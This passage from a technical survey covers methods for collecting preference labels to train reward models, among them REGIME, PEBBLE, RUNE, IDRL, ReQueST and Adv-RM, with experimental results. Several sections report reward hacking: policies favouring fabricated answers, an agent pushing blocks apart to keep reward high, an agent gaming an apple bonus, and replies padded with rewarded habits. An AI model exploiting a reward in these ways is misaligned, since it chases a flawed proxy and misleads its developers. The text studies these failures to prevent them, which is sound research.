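$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T\,\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the result of a single stage with coefficient $\beta/T$. Kim and colleagues criticise this compounding because it eventually concentrates the policy on the single highest-scoring response. In their chat experiment, a method that works this way reached a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned continued to improve, to 44.1%. The two papers want different things, since Huang and colleagues aim for the highest reward and Kim and colleagues for a particular spread of responses.

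When the reward is learned, compounding also magnifies its errors. In the fabrication example, after four stages with a coefficient of 0.2 and no new labels, the policy fabricates 78% of the time. After the first stage, it fabricates only 1% of the time, and its true reward is still slightly above the reference policy's. A batch of 1,000 pairs collected then would contain about 20 that compare the fabricated answer with another, ten times as many as a batch from the reference policy. This suggests collecting labels at every reset, while an overrated response is common enough for labellers to see but still too rare to do much damage.

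## Can states be chosen for labelling before the policy is trained?

On-policy labelling needs people to be available throughout training, and they see bad behaviour only after the policy has learned it. The alternative is to collect the labels before training, on behaviour varied enough that the reward model will be accurate whatever the policy learns to do. Christiano and colleagues' agents did badly when all their labels were collected early in training, but those labels covered only unskilled play. Labels on deliberately varied behaviour could work better.

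### Exploring first and asking once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm of this kind, REGIME, and prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy. They assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features. The true value of a policy $\pi$ is then $\phi(\pi)^\top\theta^*$, where $\phi(\pi)$ lists the features that the policy produces on average over an episode and $\theta^*$ contains the true weights. The algorithm has four stages:

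1. The agent explores without any reward and learns a model of the environment's dynamics.
2. The algorithm uses this model to choose $N$ pairs of policies that together vary all the features. The agent runs both policies in each pair and records the two trajectories.
3. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
4. The algorithm fits the weights to their answers by maximum likelihood, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and finds the policy with the highest predicted reward.

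To choose the pairs, the algorithm keeps a matrix $\Sigma$, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. In each round it picks the two policies with the largest

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}, \qquad v = \phi(\pi_0)-\phi(\pi_1),$$

and then adds $vv^\top$ to $\Sigma$. This quantity is large when the two policies differ in a combination of features that earlier pairs hardly varied. It doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so the algorithm can choose every pair before the first person is asked.

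In the earlier car example, the features were whether the car is moving and whether it is in its lane. Suppose each of four policies keeps the car in a different one of the four possible states. Two pairs then tie for the algorithm's first choice. One compares driving in the lane with parking off the road, which gives information about the sum of the two feature weights. The other compares driving outside the lane with standing still in it, which gives information about their difference. The algorithm picks one of these pairs first and the other second, then uses both equally often. Together, the two pairs determine both weights.

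### Why the guarantee holds for a policy nobody has seen

The regret bound in the earlier section required labels that cover both the better policy and the trained one, and the developer has neither when the labels are collected. REGIME gets around this by covering the difference between any two policies. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted weights, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the predicted reward, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Leaving aside errors in the dynamics model,

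$$V^*(\pi^*) - V^*(\hat\pi) \le \big(\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\big)^\top(\theta^*-\hat\theta) \le \|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\;\|\theta^*-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma}.$$

The first step holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the fitted weights, and the second follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The result has the same form as the earlier bound, a coverage term times an error on the labelled data. But here the algorithm kept choosing the pair of policies for which the coverage term was largest, so the term is small for every pair, whichever policy training produces.

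To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with high probability, REGIME needs a number of comparisons that grows as

$$N \propto \frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the length of an episode and the size of the features and weights. The number of states does not appear.

The factor $\kappa$ can be very large. It is the maximum of $1/\sigma'(x)$ over all possible gaps $x$ between the total rewards of two trajectories. When one trajectory is much better than the other, nearly everyone chooses it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap. If total rewards range from 0 to 1, $\kappa$ is about 5. If they range from 0 to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and the required number of comparisons is roughly 870 times larger.

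Zhan and colleagues reduce this factor by having people compare two actions in the same state by how well things would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Then $\kappa$ depends only on how much one wrong action can lower the total reward. If a whole journey is worth up to 5 but a wrong turn loses at most 1, $\kappa$ is about 5 again. But people have to foresee the consequences of each action, which is harder than comparing two finished journeys.

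### What the design saves

REGIME mainly saves human effort. An algorithm that Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2021 collects human feedback in every round of exploration, so people also judge trajectories needed only to learn the dynamics. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, its number of comparisons grows as $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$. REGIME may need as many trajectories, but its number of comparisons grows only as $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features and total rewards between 0 and 1, REGIME needs about 155 times fewer comparisons, ignoring constants.

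People answer all the questions in one batch, so many people can work in parallel and nobody has to wait while an agent trains. Engineers can also adjust the learning algorithm afterwards without collecting new answers.

The trajectories can also be reused. The same recordings of a household robot could be used to learn separate rewards for speed, quietness and gentle handling, provided that each reward is linear in the same features. People would have to compare the recordings again for each reward, but the robot would not have to repeat its exploration.

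REGIME's assumptions are demanding. If the list of features omits pedestrians, REGIME does not specifically select pairs of trajectories that differ in whether the car avoids one, so the reward model can remain as wrong about pedestrians as before. The dynamics model must also be accurate for every policy under consideration. Zhan and colleagues assume a method for learning such a model, citing results that show such methods exist for environments with a manageable number of states and for some larger ones with a simple structure. Searching over all pairs of policies is also a hard optimisation problem when the policies are neural networks.

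### Exploring without a list of features

PEBBLE and B-Pref follow the same idea without known features or a guarantee. Before asking any questions, the agent spends some time seeking out unfamiliar states. For each state $s$ it receives the reward

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log\|s-s^{(k)}\|,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited. A state far from all earlier ones earns a high reward, so the agent spreads out.

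Lee and colleagues introduced this stage in PEBBLE because an untrained agent moves randomly. Its clips look alike and show no coherent behaviour, so people learn little from them and find them hard to judge. They also added the stage to a reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, which discards old experience and so can't learn from the exploratory steps later. Adding it still improved results on two of three tasks, four-legged and two-legged walking. One likely reason is that people had better clips to judge, although the agent also began training with a policy that could already move.

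Distance between states is a crude substitute for features. A robot's state may contain dozens of joint angles and speeds, and the agent is rewarded as much for an unusual elbow position as for an unusual distance from the goal. PEBBLE continues to collect labels during training, so the initial exploration doesn't have to cover everything.

### Exploring where reward models disagree

Once some labels exist, they can guide the exploration. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same labels from different random starting weights. The agent receives

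$$r^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}},$$

where $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three scores. High disagreement suggests that labellers have seen few similar states. The bonus draws the agent there, and its clips then become available for labelling. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent gradually turns from exploring to earning the predicted reward.

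RUNE adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, whereas pessimism lowers them. The bonus makes sense while someone can still correct the reward model's scores. Once labelling has ended, it would only draw the policy to states where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

The researchers tested PEBBLE with the bonus on six simulated manipulation tasks, using a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The table gives the average success rate over five runs with the smaller of two labelling budgets.

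| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |

RUNE did better on every task, and doubling the number of comparisons narrowed its lead on five of the six. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any one row, because a single run can account for a large difference. On the door-closing task, PEBBLE's success rate had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

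Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses that ignore the reward model and favour unfamiliar states or states that are hard to predict. All three reduced the number of steps the agent needed to learn, but by less than RUNE did. On the door-opening task, RUNE's learned reward was closer to the true one than PEBBLE's. They measured this on states visited by a random policy, so it shows that the reward is more accurate broadly, but not whether it is more accurate on the states the trained policy visits.

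Disagreement between copies of a reward model detects only some errors. If no labelled clip shows a pedestrian, training a linear reward model leaves its weight on pedestrians at the random starting value, so copies with different starting values disagree. But if the training method favours small weights, all the copies give pedestrians no weight and agree.

### Choosing questions from a pool

Exploration determines which clips are available, and there are usually far more than people can judge. Choosing the most informative ones to label is called active selection. Ideally, the developer would always ask the question whose answer most improves the final policy. Finding that question would mean retraining the policy for every possible answer to every possible question, so researchers use simpler rules.

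The disagreement rule selects pairs for which several reward models give very different probabilities that a person would prefer the first clip. The entropy rule uses a single model and selects pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. The two rules can conflict when, for example, three models all predict 50%. The pair then has the highest possible entropy but no disagreement, perhaps because the clips are equally good. A coverage rule ignores the predictions and chooses pairs that are far from one another, so that every pair in the pool is close to a chosen one.

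B-Pref compared these rules with random selection on a four-legged walking task. Disagreement and entropy led to better policies than random selection, but coverage did not, and it also slowed selection. When the simulated teacher could declare a tie, it did so more often for pairs chosen by the uncertainty rules, yet those pairs still produced better policies.

The advantage may not extend far beyond this task. The PEBBLE experiments showed the same benefit on four-legged walking, but none on the simpler two-legged walking and cheetah running tasks. Hu and colleagues later found with QPA that asking about recent behaviour was more useful than asking where reward models disagreed. The timing of the questions made little difference in B-Pref, where halving or doubling the number asked in the first session, with the total fixed, brought no large gain on most tasks.

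The earlier example of a fabricated answer shows how these rules might behave with a language model. A pool of 10,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy contains about 20 that compare the fabricated answer with another one. If people judge 100 random pairs, they will probably see none of the 20. If several reward models disagree about the fabricated answer, the disagreement rule can select all 20 for them to judge.

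But if every copy overrates the fabricated answer by the same amount, disagreement between the copies won't reveal the error. The entropy rule is even worse, because it selects the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. With the scores from that example, the predicted probability that a person prefers the good answer to the ordinary one is 55%, and for the fabricated answer over the ordinary one it is 62%. The rule therefore selects the pairs of good and ordinary answers first, and the pool contains about 1,800 of them. An overrated response looks like a clear winner, so the rule tends to skip the responses that optimisation will favour.

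### Uncertainty about the reward, or about which policy is best

The rules so far try to improve the reward model in general. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) argues that only some of the model's uncertainty matters, because the purpose is to find a good policy. Its example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes the robot doesn't know.

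In a variant of that example, every sensible route passes a cherry and then leads to either an apple or some corn. A pear lies out of reach behind a wall. The robot's beliefs about the four rewards are independent and normally distributed with equal means, but it is much less sure about the cherry and the pear than about the apple and the corn.

| Food | Apple route | Corn route | Variance of its reward | Reduction in uncertainty about which route is better |
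|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | Collected | Collected | 9 | 0 |
| Apple | Collected | Missed | 1 | 1 |
| Corn | Missed | Collected | 1 | 1 |
| Pear | Missed | Missed | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the robot can request two exact ratings. A rule that reduces uncertainty everywhere selects the cherry and the pear. This removes 90% of the total variance, but the robot still has to guess which way to turn, and it loses an average of 0.56 in reward by guessing. If it requests ratings for the apple and the corn instead, it can determine which route is better, even though most of the original uncertainty remains.

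The method, IDRL, applies this reasoning to any set of policies. A policy's total reward is the reward of each state multiplied by how often the policy visits it, summed over all states. When one subtracts the totals of two policies, states that both visit equally often cancel out. IDRL maintains a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from the distribution and trains a policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
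2. It finds the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that is expected to tell it most about that difference, and updates the distribution with the answer.

With a linear reward and normally distributed uncertainty, the criterion in step 2 is essentially the same as REGIME's. But REGIME considers every policy because it has no answers yet, while IDRL uses the answers to rule out policies that are unlikely to be best. IDRL therefore approximates the ideal set of labels from the regret bound, which mainly covers the better policy and the trained one.

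Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A fixed exploration policy supplied clips from the whole corridor, and a simulated expert rated 20 of them. The table shows how much less true reward the resulting policies earned than a policy trained on the true reward, so lower is better.

| How the clips were chosen | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
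|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To reduce uncertainty everywhere | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates chosen once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated after every answer | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing clips to reduce uncertainty everywhere was no better than choosing them at random. IDRL did much better, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL first selected clips near the start of the corridor, then clips from other parts as the learned policy began to move along it.

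With fixed candidates, as in the third row, IDRL could have chosen all 20 clips before the expert rated any of them. This is because the remaining uncertainty in this statistical model depends on which clips the expert has rated, not on the ratings themselves. This version achieved a little under half of the full improvement over random selection for the swimming robot, and about a quarter for the four-legged one. The rest came from using the ratings to revise the candidates.

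The advantage was less consistent with neural networks. On eight standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL learned faster on average. It was clearly better on some tasks, such as a hopping robot, but worse than random selection on a few, including the cheetah task. It also took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, against 20 for the simpler methods, because it trained three extra policies. The extra computation is worthwhile only when labels are expensive and simulation takes little compute.

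A reward model trained this way may also be less useful in other environments. If someone removes the wall in the food example, the robot can reach the pear, but the reward model hasn't learned the pear's value. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises to new environments. A developer who wants to reuse the reward model in new environments therefore has a reason to label some states that no current candidate policy visits.

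### When broad coverage is affordable

Covering everything in advance is realistic when a few features describe all that people care about. Doubling the number of features then quadruples the number of comparisons in REGIME's bound, regardless of the number of states. The bound is more useful for showing this growth than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With 10 features, total rewards between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its leading term is about 260,000 comparisons. PEBBLE needed only 1,400 on its simulated walking and running tasks, which lack difficulties that a worst-case guarantee has to allow for.

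Without known features, coverage quickly becomes impossible. Dividing each measurement of a robot's state into ten ranges gives 1,000 cells for three measurements and $10^{20}$ for twenty. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

A language model's internal representation could provide features, but there may be thousands of them. With 4,096 features, $d^2$ is about 17 million, and the bound multiplies this by other factors. The features also change whenever the reward model's inner layers are retrained, so labels chosen to cover the old features may not cover the new ones. For language models, it is therefore more practical to choose the prompts in advance, collect a varied first batch of responses, and keep part of the labelling budget for responses the policy produces later.

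Physical danger is another limit, because exploration has to reach a state before anyone can label it. A simulated car can drive towards a pedestrian as often as the algorithm requires, but for a real car, the developer would need to construct clips of this without driving at anyone.

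## How can people label situations that no agent has reached?

On-policy labelling and exploration provide labels only for states that an agent has reached. Some states, such as the bottom of a cliff, are too harmful to reach even once. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to score such states correctly anyway.

A person can often recognise danger in an artificial video. Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") on this ability. The method generates trajectories that no agent has followed, and a person then labels them.

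### Generating a trajectory worth labelling

ReQueST has four steps:

1. An agent moves around without any reward. Its recordings train a generative model, which learns what starting states look like and what each action leads to.
2. The algorithm searches for artificial trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. The user marks each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The algorithm retrains several copies of the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2, until the user is satisfied.

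The agent then uses the generative model to predict where its actions lead, and the reward model to score the predictions.

The generative model assigns a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ a likelihood proportional to

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This measures whether the world would respond to the actions in that way. It ignores how likely anyone is to choose them, so a video of a car swerving off the road can count as realistic even if no competent driver would do it.

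The search in step 2 maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda\log p(\tau).$$

The acquisition function $J$ estimates how useful a label on the trajectory would be, and $\lambda$ is the weight on realism, measured by log-likelihood. Suppose one trajectory's $J$ is 5 higher than another's, but its log-likelihood is 30 lower. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search picks the first trajectory, because it gains 5 from $J$ and loses 3 from the lower log-likelihood. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 30, so the search picks the second, more realistic trajectory.

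When states are images, the search adjusts a short code instead of thousands of pixels, and a decoder network turns the code into an image. This keeps the images somewhat realistic even when $\lambda$ is zero.

The reward model is a group of four classifiers. Averaging their predictions gives each step a probability of being good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward is the average of three fixed values, weighted by those probabilities. In one experiment, the values were 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. With these values, a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe gets a reward of −0.1, so even a small chance of being unsafe can make the reward negative.

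### Four kinds of question

ReQueST uses four acquisition functions and generates a separate trajectory for each.

| What the search maximises | How ReQueST calculates it | Error that a label can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, $J_u$ | Average KL divergence of each classifier's prediction from the group's average | The existing labels leave the score undetermined |
| High predicted reward, $J_+$ | Sum of the predicted rewards | The reward model overrates behaviour that a policy would adopt |
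| Low predicted reward, $J_-$ | Minus the sum of the predicted rewards | The labels lack examples of danger, or the reward model treats something harmless as unsafe |
| Novelty, $J_n$ | Average dissimilarity from the labelled trajectories | The reward model is wrong in a region without labels, even if all its copies agree |

A step adds about 0.69 to the average in $J_u$ if two classifiers are certain that it is good and the other two are certain that it is unsafe, and nothing if all four agree. ReQueST measures novelty by the distance between states, without using the predictions. It gives two states a similarity of $e^{-\text{distance}}$, which is 1 for identical states and about 0.05 at a distance of 3, and looks for trajectories with a low average similarity to the labelled ones.

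In the example where the reward model overrates a fabricated answer, searching for high predicted reward would find the fabrication immediately. The same search does not help when the model underrates the good answer, for example by scoring it 0.4 while scoring the ordinary answer 0.5 and the fabricated one 0. The highest and lowest scores are correct, and the wrong score is between them. Only a search based on uncertainty or novelty could find the error.

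### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, with programs in place of human labellers. They compared it with two methods that could get labels only for real trajectories in the training environment. One followed the policy that was best according to the current reward model, and the other acted at random. Each reward model started with a few labelled demonstrations, except in the digit task.

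The clearest result came from a navigation task in which an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. The agent started in the corner farthest from the trap during training, but in the test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods' agents had never reached the trap during training, and their reward models classified none of the unsafe states correctly. In the test, these agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal.

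The search also found an overestimate before the agent could exploit it. The demonstrations ran up and to the right towards the goal, and the first reward model extrapolated to predict even higher reward further in that direction. The first trajectories with high predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later ones ended inside the goal.

The second task was to classify handwritten digits. The comparison methods could only use labels for the digits 5 to 9, while the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST could generate any digit for labeling and did substantially better. In the third task, car racing, the training and test races had the same distribution of starting states. ReQueST still did better, because the comparison methods mostly collected labels for similar stretches of driving, in which the car rarely left the road. Across the tasks, ReQueST's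 final performance was at least twice that of the comparison methods, although each result averages only three runs.

When the researchers tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST lost its advantage in the first two tasks and did about as well as the comparison methods or worse. Real recordings are the better source of labels if the agent will meet only situations like those in its training environment and reaching them is safe.

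Choosing trajectories with the acquisition functions also worked better than sampling them at random from the generative model. The difference was largest in car racing. In the other two tasks, the acquisition functions mainly reduced the number of labels needed. The researchers then removed the functions one at a time and varied the weight on realism.

| Task | Change between training and test | Best weight on realism | Functions whose removal hurt |
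|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Different digits | Intermediate | Uncertainty, and novelty early on |
| Navigation | Opposite starting corner | Zero | Uncertainty |
| Car racing | None | Maximum | Low predicted reward most of all |

For digits, the researchers used only uncertainty and novelty. Novelty helped at first, but it kept producing grainy versions of a few digits. Once there were enough labels, removing it improved the results. In car racing, aiming for low predicted reward mattered most because it produced videos of the car leaving the road, which were otherwise scarce. With the maximum weight on realism, every state had to follow from the previous one according to the generative model.

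The experiments don't support relying on a single function in every environment. For example, removing the function that seeks high predicted reward did no harm in navigation, even though that function had exposed the overestimate in the far corner. The other functions probably led to labels that corrected the same mistake.

### The generative model needs coverage too

ReQueST moves part of the coverage problem from the reward model to the generative model. If the recordings contain no icy roads, the generative model may show a car gripping an icy road as well as a dry one. The user would then correctly label a video of something that cannot happen, and the reward model would still lack examples of skids.

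The navigation and digit experiments don't test whether a learned model can generate kinds of situations that its training data lacked. In navigation, the researchers wrote the model of the environment by hand and let the search place the agent anywhere in the square, including inside the trap. They describe their comparison of realism weights there as a sanity check, since only a weight of zero could work. In the digit task, the generative model had learned from all ten digits, including the five missing from the training environment.

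A trajectory that strays far from the recordings may be very informative in theory, but a person may not understand what it shows. In car racing, the search produced incomprehensible videos even with a high weight on realism, until the researchers made every video start from a real state and changed how the search represented trajectories. Simulated users probably make unrealistic trajectories look more useful than they would be in practice, because a program with access to the true reward can label strange videos without fatigue or guesswork.

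Collecting the recordings can also be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues used random policies, which in a real car would cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent. They point out that one set of recordings can be reused for many later tasks, so the accidents need not be repeated for each new reward. They also suggest recording safe demonstrations by people.

### A test with people in a 3D world

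Rahtz, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI (2022) tried that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replacing both the random policies and the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a small arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

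Twenty contractors first spent 160 person-hours exploring, with instructions to go everywhere and do as many different things as possible without falling. The researchers trained the generative model on the resulting 15,000 trajectories. Contractors then spent 10 person-hours labelling artificial videos by drawing a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its minimum near the edge. They labelled 500 videos of random actions, then 100 with high predicted reward and 100 with low. The researchers did not use the uncertainty or novelty functions.

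The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent acting at random. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors during exploration.

Those mistakes meant that the generative model's training data included some falls, so the researchers removed every trajectory that contained one, retrained the model and collected new labels on its videos. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractors had given the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to assign low reward there without an example of a fall.

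This method works only if people can see danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper turns a safe state into a disaster almost instantly. They suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, in the hope that the generative model will apply what it learns to porcelain. People also have to recognise the danger when they see it, and enough of them must be able to explore safely, which few could do in a helicopter.

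In a second version of the arena, the standard agent's reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks. The agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and barely attempted the task. The contractors labeled being close to the blocks as bad, and only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task. This agent still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

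The form of the labels mattered a great deal. With only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. The curves gave it information about every approach to an apple, including those that stopped short.

Performance levelled off at about 250 labelled videos, and Rahtz and colleagues suspected that video quality was the main obstacle. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long videos sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to give a score of 0 when they could not tell what was happening, which was also the score for a harmless view of a wall. The reward model therefore could not learn from these labels whether a blurred scene was safe or merely unintelligible. However, the agent planned with the same generative model,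 so the reward model was at least scoring the same kind of imperfect image that it had learned from.

The labellers could not correct some errors. The researchers had written a rule giving a large bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly fell, since this normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple, turning away and looking back. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. Doing this in a real factory or road would expose people to agents that the method is supposed to make safe first.

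### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

A language model has no dynamics to learn first, so a person can write a persuasive but false answer, or a program can search for one. Reading such an answer is usually harmless, so the main benefit of constructing it is efficiency. In the fabrication example, a developer who relied on sampling from the reference policy would have to draw about 500,000 pairs to obtain 1,000 that compare the fabricated answer with another one.

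Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do the searching. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The first, with scores $\hat r_1$, is the one under attack, and the second, with scores $\hat r_2$, provides another opinion. The searching model receives the reward

$$\hat r_1(x,y) - k\,\hat r_2(x,y)$$

if the first model scores the response above the average for that prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. The weight $k$ was between 8 and 12. This combines two of ReQueST's acquisition functions, high predicted reward and uncertainty, and also requires the second model to consider the response bad.

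In the fabrication example, suppose the second reward model scores all three answers correctly. With $k = 8$, and ignoring the rescaling of the scores, the searching model's reward is 1 − 0 = 1 for the fabricated answer and 0.7 − 5.6 = −4.9 for the good one, so the search finds the fabrication. If both reward models overrate the fabrication equally, its reward is 1 − 8 = −7, and the search avoids it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which also affects uncertainty in ReQueST.

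The search found errors in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the response with the higher score was worse in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs. For responses from a policy trained too long against the reward model, the figure was only 18% to 24%, because those responses often had odd formatting but were otherwise good. A search aimed at errors can therefore find more of them than on-policy labelling, although some may be in responses that an ordinary policy would never produce.

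To correct the reward model, the researchers paired each response they found with an ordinary response that scored above average, and automatically labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the search once. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before they deteriorated. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the best policy improved only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

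Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the responses were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. A simpler method, which uses responses to other prompts as the bad examples, also made training more stable, but not as much as Adv-RM did.

Automatic labels save money, but they may be wrong when the second reward model is wrong. Human judges disagreed with the automatic label on up to a fifth of the pairs in a small sample, which is a reason to have people check the labels. With only 1,000 pairs per round, checking would cost little compared with an ordinary labelling project. The original proposal, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), was to search for cases where a reward model and human judges disagree, but Bukharin and colleagues considered this too expensive.

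A search for overrated responses also misses good responses that the reward model scores too low. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to look for both false positives and false negatives. On-policy labelling tends to miss the false negatives.

### Correcting one error may leave others

Training a reward model on one kind of error does not necessarily protect it against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered responses automatically, for instance by misspelling words, swapping words or inserting an irrelevant sentence. They trained reward models not to score an altered response above the original. Training on altered words often gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa, although reward models trained on inserted sentences also gained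 some protection against altered words. Training on several kinds of alteration together generally worked best, but no reward model resisted every attack. Policies trained with the more robust reward models stayed closer to the reference policy, and a language model judge modestly preferred their answers.

Matched examples can help even without retraining. *HARVE* (2026) collected 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a reward model, covering 13 kinds of exploit. Eight reward models failed badly on some of them. The method compares a reward model's internal activity on the two responses in a small number of pairs, identifies the directions in that activity associated with exploits, and removes them from the final layer that calculates the score. This made the reward models more robust than further training on examples did, and largely preserved their general accuracy.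 The method still depends on someone having found examples of the relevant exploit.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence against relying on known exploits. They trained a policy to reply to patients as a clinical counsellor. During training, a separate language model read samples of the policy's replies and described 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as packing several questions into one reply. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay".

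The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits and the preferred reply showed none. They added the pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against this model, its score on an outside benchmark again improved at first and then declined, while its learned reward kept rising. Its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones.

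How the researchers chose the preferred replies may have contributed. Each reply needed a top-quarter score from the original reward model, so some probably had other features that model overrated. These pairs train the new reward model to avoid rewarding the 20 known habits, but they can't correct a flaw that both replies share, and they may reinforce a flaw that is more common in the preferred reply. People might have caught some of these flaws if they had chosen the better reply themselves.

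Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once and on one task. With Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues searched for errors again after retraining. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded, but a policy that trains for longer or searches differently may still find errors that their search missed.

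## What can be done when no new labels are available?

The methods so far all need someone to judge new examples. Sometimes a developer has only a fixed set of comparisons, perhaps because the labelling budget has run out or because another organisation collected the data. The policy then moves away from the labelled examples as it trains. The developer can still refit the reward model, giving more weight to the old labels closest to what the policy now does, or restrict the policy to where the reward model is likely to be accurate.

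### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting counts each old example in proportion to its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The same ratio appears in the earlier error bound. Ackermann and colleagues applied this method to the comparisons used to train a reward model.

Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every labelled pair. The probability of drawing a prompt $x$ and two responses, and of the labeller preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$, is then proportional to

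$$\rho(x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\;P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x).$$

If the current policy $\pi$ had written the responses, $\pi$ would replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the other factors would stay the same. The prompts have not changed, and a labeller's choice depends on the responses, not on which policy wrote them. Dividing the new probability by the old one therefore leaves

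$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write each of the two responses, the pair gets a weight $w$ of 4. Multiplying each comparison's loss by $w$ gives, on average, the loss that new labels on the current policy's responses would give. The developer needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the old responses, but must know the policy that wrote them. This rules out many public datasets and responses written by people.

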